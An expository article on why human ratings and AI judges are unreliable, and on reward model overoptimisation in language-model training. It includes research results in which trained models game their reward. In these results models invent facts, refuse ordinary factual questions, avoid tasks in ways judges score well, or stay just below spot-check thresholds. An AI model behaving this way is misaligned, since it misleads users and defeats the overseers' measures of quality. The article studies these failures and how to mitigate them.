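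The same person sometimes rates very similar items differently. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers from 0 to 100, one person's ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were on the same scale, the figure was 36%. One PRISM rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

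Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies by their likely cause. In 25, they judged that the content offered no basis for a real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. For example, a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion, and the other four looked like careless or confused rating. These proportions apply only to ratings already identified as inconsistent.

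In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Averaging would cancel out random noise, but here it would tilt the result towards leniency. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The scale may explain part of this. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters will tend to look more reliable. Removing people from a small panel also flips some close votes, no matter who is removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also studied ratings out of 100, and choosing between two answers may be easier. They accept that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when the answers clearly differ in quality.

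Raters can each be consistent and still judge different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could give the same answer the same rating every time, so checking each rater's repeated ratings would not reveal the difference.

Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly swapping them. After participants picked one of two answers, Wu sometimes showed them the other as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. This suggests that many preferences are weak, but it doesn't show that the original choices were random, because people made them before the swap.

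### What judges learn from labels that nobody rated

Raters aren't the only source of misleading patterns in training labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines AI judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step that caused it to fail. One set of 311 logs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. The benchmark's creators had inserted an instruction that caused an error at one step, then let the agent continue, so they could label the fault without human ratings.

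Because of how the faults were inserted, the faulty step was the last one with written reasoning from the agent in 310 of the 311 logs. Anyone could therefore identify the faulty step 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading any of the text.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on the labels, twice each, and tested them on logs from other tasks. The fine-tuned models scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, a much larger model without this training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text about the task, but left the faulty step unchanged.

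| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | 98 and 99 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | 36 and 31 |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 58.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not fine-tuned | 57.2% | 9 |

The smaller judge had learned almost nothing except where the reasoning stopped. The larger one had learned more, since it still scored about 64% to 69% after the change, better than GPT-4.1. That doesn't prove it understood the errors, because the faulty steps could also be identified by their wording. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found all 311.

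The test was small, with one agent and one method of inserting errors, and the judges were not reward models. But it shows that a model can learn the wrong cue even from correct labels. Testing on new logs didn't expose the problem, because the same procedure had produced those logs and left the same trace in them. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to favour length will predict new choices well if the raters also favour length. A developer could check for this by padding answers with harmless extra sentences and seeing whether their scores rise.

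## AI judges tested against human raters and against outcomes

Developers usually test an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This can show that the judge is an adequate substitute for those raters, but not that it is better than they are, because every disagreement counts as the judge's mistake.

Suppose each of 100 questions has a better and a worse answer, and a panel of raters picks the better one 85 times. Judge A picks the better answer 95 times, including all 85 that the panel got right. Judge B makes the same choices as the panel.

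| | Picks the better answer | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 85 | – |
| Judge A | 95 | 90 |
| Judge B | 85 | 100 |

A developer who has only the panel's choices will prefer judge B. To discover that A is better, the developer needs a criterion that doesn't come from the panel, and nobody has one for most of the answers that AI judges rate. The psychologist at Goldberg's suicide prevention centre had the same problem with callers whose fate he never learned. Tests on tasks with a recorded outcome are therefore the most informative, but they are much less common than tests against human raters.

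### Predicting rearrest from parole hearings

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess each person's risk of being arrested again. The study compared their predictions with those of a machine learning model trained on 91 administrative variables from 4,000 cases. GPT-5 beat this actuarial baseline without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

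Laqueur and Copus see language models as a cross between clinical and actuarial prediction. A language model combines information by algorithm, as an actuarial rule does, but it also has general knowledge and can use rare details that standard forms don't record, as a clinician can. For example, if a prisoner mentioned at his hearing that a stroke had left him unable to walk, the administrative variables might well miss it, but a model reading the transcript could take it into account.

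The sample is small, however. If 30 of the 113 people were arrested again and a model's true AUC was 0.70, its measured AUC could easily fall between about 0.58 and 0.82. Comparing two models on the same people is somewhat more precise, but a modest lead could still be luck. GPT-5 was also one of seven models, and the best of seven on a small sample tends to look better than it is.

The study also doesn't meet Meehl's same-data condition. The language models had the transcripts and the baseline had the administrative variables, so each may have had information that the other lacked. GPT-5 may have predicted better because hearings contain useful evidence, because it combines evidence well, or both. Adding its prediction to the baseline as a 92nd variable would show whether the two captured different information. The baseline was a statistical model, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5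 would predict better than parole board members.

GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. This undermines one of the main attractions of language models, their ability to give reasons for each case. A prisoner who is told that he scored badly because he had no job offer might find a job and get the same score next time. The weights in an actuarial rule may be crude, but they show how each factor affected the score.

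A language model may add little when it has only the facts that a statistical model already uses. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, tabular data about defendants and asked which were most likely to reoffend. The researchers then fitted a regression that included those data, a statistical model's predictions and a score based on the language model's answers. The score had no significant explanatory power beyond that of the other variables.

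GPT-4o-mini's explanations suggest a reason. The model tended to put a defendant's past arrests and convictions ahead of other factors, but criminal history did not predict reoffending in this group. A rule fitted to the group's outcomes would have given it little weight. General knowledge can therefore mislead a model when a group differs from the usual pattern.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, by Brown, Yan and colleagues, found that conventional models trained on local data predicted better from electronic health records than language models did. Taken together, these results suggest that a language model is most likely to beat an actuarial rule when the evidence is in text that the rule can't use.

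A language model may also decline to predict. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reproduces GPT-4o's response to the case of a defendant with two earlier convictions who was charged with drug possession. The response described future behaviour as "challenging to accurately predict" and contained no forecast. A test that drops such cases scores the model only on the cases it predicts, an advantage that Burgess's psychiatrists also had.

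### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming give developers a criterion they can apply during training. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

Such a check measures the outcome directly instead of predicting it. But training on checked results resembles the actuarial approach in that the model learns from recorded outcomes instead of people's opinions. A checker always gives a wrong solution 0, regardless of its length, while a reward model can learn its raters' preference for long answers.

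The resemblance is closest when developers use checked results to train a judge, which then rates answers that nobody has checked. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tried this in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) with GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known solutions. They sampled several answers to each problem, paired one that reached the right solution with one that didn't, and trained the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to pick the correct one.

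A judge trained on pairs that were all about maths improved from 78.5 to 83.0 on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. This was the best result in the category among the four kinds of training data compared. Its score on difficult chat questions barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. Its score on safety questions rose by about ten points, which is harder to explain given the training subject. Perhaps some of the benefit came from practice at comparing answers rather than from the subject matter.

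Somebody still has to choose what the program checks. A solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling errors gets full marks, and so does code that passes all five tests but would fail a sixth. Such checks also don't measure whether a reply to a grieving customer is tactful, and no amount of training on arithmetic will provide a standard for tact.

### Training judges without human labels

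Most answers can't be checked in this way, so developers looked for other ways to avoid collecting human labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better of two answers, and developers train on its choices as they would on a person's. Anthropic used the method in 2022 to make a model less harmful, with a written list of principles to guide the choices. In 2023, a Google team reported that people liked summaries from a model trained with AI feedback about as much as those from a model trained with human feedback. That is a good reason to use AI feedback, which is cheaper. But the team again measured success by people's preferences, so the comparison couldn't show whether the AI's choices were sounder than the raters'.

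In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a judge on pairs of answers, and they knew which answer was better from how they had made each pair. A language model first answers a user's request. It then changes the request slightly and writes a good answer to the changed version. This second answer serves as the bad answer to the original request. For example, if the user asks how to prune an apple tree, the bad answer might be good advice on planting one.

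The judge in training compares each pair up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The researchers keep one line of reasoning that reaches the right verdict, or discard the pair if none does. They train the judge on the reasoning they kept, and the improved judge then produces the reasoning for the next round.

| Test | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 75.4 | 88.3 |
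| Agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer2, averaged over both answer orders | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer2, counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders | 56.5% | 60.6% |

Training the same model in a similar way on about 10,000 human annotations gave a RewardBench score of 85.6, slightly below the score from the artificial pairs. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot conversations, barely changed, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

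The way the pairs are made can leave a pattern that the judge learns, as with the inserted faults in Xu and Gao's study. Here the bad answer always addresses a different question, so a judge could do well by checking whether the answer is on topic. But the judge also improved on HelpSteer2, whose pairs were not made this way, which indicates that it learned something more useful than checking the topic.

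### Deciding whether a model may replace annotators

No single raw agreement rate counts as good on every task. A model that matches the majority verdict 70% of the time does poorly if the typical person matches it 90% of the time, but well if the typical person matches it 65%. Newer tests therefore compare the model with individual raters.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with each human rater in turn. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have all rated the same items. The test first checks whether Ann or the model agrees more closely with Ben and Cara on each item. It then calculates the share of items on which each does at least as well as the other, so ties count for both. The model beats Ann if its share is significantly higher than her share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The test repeats the comparison for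 Ben and Cara, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A model can win against an expert if it does at least as well on 70% of items and the expert does at least as well on 80%, because 70 is more than 80 − 20. A pass may therefore mean only that the model is good enough for its price.

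Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to an AI judge's usual job. That failure is hard to interpret because each pair of conversations had only about two expert ratings on average. The test sets one expert aside, so it often compared the model with only one remaining expert's rating.

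Success also varied within a task, which the overall result would not show. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the raters' majority verdict or, for numerical ratings, their mean. In Goldberg's data, a simple actuarial formula was more accurate than this kind of composite of the psychologists' judgments. A model as accurate as the formula would have had to depart from the psychologists' average, and would have scored lower on this test for doing so.

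*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that works even when different people have rated different items, which is common in crowdsourcing. The test measures agreement among three human ratings of each item, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and measures agreement again. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The comparison is repeated 300 times with resampled items, and the model passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha after the swap must stay above 0.34.

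The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of the 201 combinations. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Human raters agreed very closely on the loneliness dataset, with an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel's members agreed with one another more closely when the model was included than when it was left out. One would expect this if the model reproduced the raters' shared judgments with less noise, as in bootstrapping. The closer agreement does not show whether those judgments were correct.

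Omar and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to check whether models that agree with people are also accurate. The dataset contains many people's labels for small photographs that already had recorded labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. So on this task, agreement with people was an excellent guide to accuracy.

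Photographs of animals and vehicles are a favourable case for the test because people who mislabel a blurry picture presumably make different mistakes. If three raters agree on all of 100 items but share a mistake on 15, a perfect judge will disagree with them 15 times, lower the panel's agreement and fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test based on human ratings. In their simulation of such a bias, the test still rarely passed a model that was noisier than the raters, but this doesn't show whether it would pass a model without the bias.

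In most of this study's datasets of preferences between AI outputs, the human alpha was below 0.2. The test allows more loss when people disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes much of the material that developers most want AI judges to rate.

### Whether AI judges are as consistent as rules

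Developers can remove or average out the randomness in an AI judge's verdicts. This doesn't make the judge as consistent as an actuarial rule, because its verdicts can also shift when irrelevant details of the input change.

The simplest example is the order of the answers. In the HelpSteer2 results above, the trained judge was right 71.0% of the time on average but right in both orders for only 60.6% of pairs, so for about 21% of pairs it was right in one order and wrong in the other. That figure was 18% before training, so training made the judge more accurate but not more consistent.

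These reversals mostly cancelled out. The judge was right 71.6% of the time in one order and 70.3% in the other, so it had no strong general preference for the first or second answer. Its errors were more like noise than bias, and a developer can reduce them by asking for a verdict in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict. This precaution is even more important for a judge that always leans towards the first answer.

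AI judges can also rank two answers one way when scoring them separately and the opposite way when comparing them directly, as *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because it compares answers by their scores.

Yang and colleagues trained an AI judge to give the same verdict when only the order, length, formatting or supposed source model of the answers changed. They also rewarded it when the scores it gave answers separately matched its direct comparisons between them. On one test set, the agreement of an 8-billion-parameter model with human annotations rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but only to 74.5% without the reward for matching scores. Consistency can evidently be taught to some extent, though Yang and colleagues claim to have reduced only selected biases.

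An AI judge shows self-preference when it is biased towards its own answers. This bias is difficult to measure by comparing the judge's choices with those of human raters. If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and raters pick them 50% of the time, the judge may be biased, or the raters may have missed real merits in its answers. Tasks with checkable answers can separate the two explanations. For example, a researcher could give the judge pairs of maths solutions in which exactly one is correct and look at its mistakes. An unbiased judge should wrongly choose its own solution about as often as it wrongly chooses another model's, provided that the wrong solutions are equally convincing.

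The wording of the prompt also matters, sometimes a great deal, and it seems to matter more than the choice of weights does in Dawes's sums. When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, the share of raters that the model beat rose from 0 to 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini rating summaries, but fell from 0.55 to 0.03 for GPT-4o rating emotional support given to queer teenagers.

The newer models in the study by Omar and colleagues varied less overall. The four prompting methods tried on every model produced pass rates between 35% and 41%. But when each model used its best prompt for each dataset, the number of passing combinations of model and dataset rose from 71 to 95. Part of that increase is probably luck. A judge with a 5% chance of passing wrongly on one prompt has up to a 23% chance of passing wrongly on at least one of five. A developer should choose the prompt on one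 set of items and run the test on another, just as a rule's builders should test its weights on new cases.

### Errors that several models share

Developers often use a panel of AI judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. How much a panel helps depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth this many independent judges:

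$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those 51 items, the models heavily overused the label "contradiction".

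Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/$\rho$, so a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten models, whose combined votes provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Treating the votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so a margin of error calculated that way should be about 1.7 times as wide. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

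Human panels also share errors, perhaps more than AI panels do. The ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated about 0.63 with one another, and most of what the ratings had in common was error. By the same formula, the 29 psychologists were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the AI panels, but a developer who rejects an AI panel because its members share errors needs to know how strongly the human panel's errors correlate on the same items.

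### Reliable assessments without an outcome

Several recent studies have compared language models with professionals in courts and prisons. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. *Comparing AI and Human judges* used real cases and found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were consistent across repeated runs and between models.

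The choice of benchmark matters even more for parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared three models' recommendations with human decisions in 150 cases, but those decisions may be a poor standard. In an earlier study using arrest records, Laqueur and Copus estimated that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. A model that matched every decision of such a board would score perfectly on agreement while keeping the same low-risk people in prison.

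*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025) shows most clearly that reliable ratings may not be valid. Human experts and language models assessed invented offenders using the HCR-20 checklist. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did. They also consistently gave higher overall risk scores than the experts and often recommended more intensive management.

The greater agreement means that an offender's assessment would depend less on which model made it. It is not evidence that the models' higher scores were right. The offenders were invented, so the study could not measure validity by checking the scores against who reoffended.

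The models also gave more weight to history and other fixed risk factors, while the experts gave more weight to recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation. In the meta-analysis by Ogonah and colleagues, the historical items of the HCR-20 alone predicted violence at least as well as the full checklist, which gives some support to the models' emphasis. But GPT-4o-mini also emphasised criminal history in a group where such history had no predictive value. Which emphasis is better probably depends on the population.

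If the models added a few points to everyone's score, they would still rank offenders in the same order, and their validity, measured as a correlation, would not change. But more people would score above a fixed cutoff for detention. A hospital could check for both problems by having the models score the old files of patients it has since discharged and comparing the scores with what those patients did afterward.

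## What happens when a system is trained to score well with the model

Developers who use a reward model adjust a language model until its answers score higher, so any type of answer that the reward model overrates becomes more common. By contrast, nobody selected or trained Meehl's patients to raise their predicted scores, and each patient's questionnaire profile stayed the same whether a psychologist or an equation rated it.

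The largest difference between Meehl's setting and AI training is that developers can optimise an AI system much harder against the model that scores it. An applicant can practise for an admission test, but a developer can generate ten thousand answers and keep the one with the best score, or train the system to produce answers that score well. This can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. A model that rates ordinary answers more accurately than people do can therefore still be a worse target for training.

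### Choosing the best of 100 answers

The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-*n* sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then correlate 0.71 with quality, which is much higher than the hiring formulas' correlation with job performance. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5, but the quality of the answer with that score averages only about 1.8.

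The general formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error are independent and normal with means of zero, it is:

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Here the two variances are equal, so half of any high score is luck.

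| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Quality if chosen by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A developer who takes the scores at face value will be increasingly disappointed as *n* grows. But quality keeps rising, so this kind of error never makes further selection harmful.

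A reward model can track quality better than a human rater overall and still make a rare, large error that the rater would catch. Suppose the reward model's errors on ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rater's errors have one of 1.5. One answer in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its quality to −2. The rater recognises the flaw, but the reward model scores the answer at 8. Across all answers, the reward model's scores still have a correlation of 0.86 with quality, compared with 0.55 for the rater's.

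| Answers to choose from | Average quality, reward model choosing | Average quality, rater choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | 2.14 |

The reward model is the better judge of ordinary answers, and its scores are the better way to choose among a few of them. But among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed answer always gets the highest score, so the selected answer has a 63% chance of being flawed. An ordinary validity study would probably miss the problem, since a sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no flawed ones.

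### Errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can remove the benefit of selection altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for errors that are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the developer raises the required score, the average quality of the answers that qualify falls back to that of an unselected answer.

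Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². An error above 10 then occurs once in 100 answers, while quality almost never exceeds 10. Almost every score above 10 is therefore due to a large error, which is independent of quality. Answers that score above 10 have an average quality of only about 0.2, and those above 100 only about 0.02. With the normal errors of the first example, an answer that scored 10 would have an expected quality of 5.

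The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the original did. But if scores are heavy-tailed, a model could raise its average score without limit, with hardly any KL divergence, by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score.

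Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. If 1% of answers used the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would be large, about 13, but the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

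This is reassuring about those two models. But normal-looking scores are evidence, not proof, that the errors are well behaved too, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. In the example with the flawed answers, no error was larger than 10 points, and the harm arose because the large errors occurred only in bad answers.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers. They used both best-of-*n*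 sampling and reinforcement learning to optimise it. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

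Each curve has its own α, which reflects how fast quality improves at first, and its own β, which reflects how fast overoptimisation erodes the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching that distance takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started, but it also has to move further for the same improvement.

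The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, a reward model may keep adding points for length far beyond the point where it helps. Noise like that in the best-of-100 example can't explain the fall.

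Larger reward models had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same distance.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

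Training against an imperfect score does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's true score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them perfectly. The article also describes work showing that true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

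### Reward models and judges with similar accuracy

Two newer experiments show that testing a model on ordinary answers tells us little about its value as a training target. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both reward models picked the better answer in about 80% of test pairs. Two larger reward models served as the measure of true quality.

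By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Noise could account for part of this. The share for the best-of-100 example would be 29%, measured the same way, with scores and quality each in standard deviations. But in one closely tracked training run, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the score became less trustworthy as training continued. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing.

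The two reward models also produced very different behaviour. Language models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in answer to 97% to 100% of questions about things that didn't exist, such as imaginary laws and companies, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama reward model invented details much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts, and the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail while the Llama model favoured answers that seemed diligent.

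AI judges can also differ more when systems are trained to score well with them than when they are only used as raters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some gave a mark immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The two kinds agreed with the larger judge to a fairly similar extent.

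Language models trained against judges that scored answers without reasoning first showed the familiar pattern, in which scores rose with the judge used in training and fell with the larger judge. Giving these judges detailed rubrics didn't solve the problem. Language models trained against the reasoning judges scored very highly with the larger judge too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task in a way that judges rated as appropriate.

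The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a popular creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model using this approach beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. The researchers had even added a rule against such answers to the larger judge's instructions. This result also casts some doubt on experiments that use a gold model, because a model may get a high gold score by exploiting the gold model too.

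Rubrics can be overoptimised too. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score used in training kept rising, reaching 72%, while performance on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. In a science experiment, the score on a separate test fell 22 points from its peak.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. In the best-of-100 example, averaging nine reward models with independent errors would raise the quality of the winner from 1.77 to 2.38. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the nine AI judges described earlier, quality would rise only to 2.08, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.13.

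*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging reward models can help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately than when they start from the same pretrained model, but that even then all members share some failures.

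*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several AI evaluators to reward a model's solutions to school maths problems, then measured the model's accuracy against the known answers. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with prolonged training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. This is stronger evidence than a gold model can provide, because the answer key doesn't depend on another model's scores.

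### More data and fresh labels

A reward model's score is easier to trust when the model is trained on more comparisons. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 answers, 42% of the score gain was not real with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% with those trained on 80,000.

The best quality a developer can reach seems to grow much more slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the peak gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The theory behind the result also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising sooner.

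Another option is to collect new labels on the trained model's own answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. People can then correct the reward model's mistakes that the language model has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues predicted from their fitted curve that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. By that formula, going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. The extra rounds don't recover any of the score lost to noise.

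In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with a small language model and a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and none eliminated it. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was safer, because a model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

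### Spot checks and penalties

Wang and colleagues tested a way to use good ratings more sparingly. While training a language model against the Qwen reward model, they replaced the reward model's score with the gold score for a random share of answers. They also penalized the language model when the reward model had overrated one of those answers by more than a set amount. When they checked a smaller share of answers, they raised the penalty to keep the expected penalty the same. Two AI judges from another model family then compared the language model's answers from before and after training.

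| Training method | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 5%, no fines | 68.0% |
| Random checks on 20%, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks on answers where two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. The targeted checks in the fifth row had the highest win rate, but their lead over random checks at a similar planned rate could have been due to chance. The language model also showed weak signs of learning to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check.

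The last two rows show that the length penalty shortened the answers but also reduced their quality. A developer who treats length as the only problem may remove useful detail along with the padding.

In practice, a check would need a person or an expensive test, and either could be wrong, whereas the gold model here was right by definition. The language models were also small, and AI judges gave the final verdicts. I would still give spot checks more weight than a general length penalty, because they test the answers that training produces.

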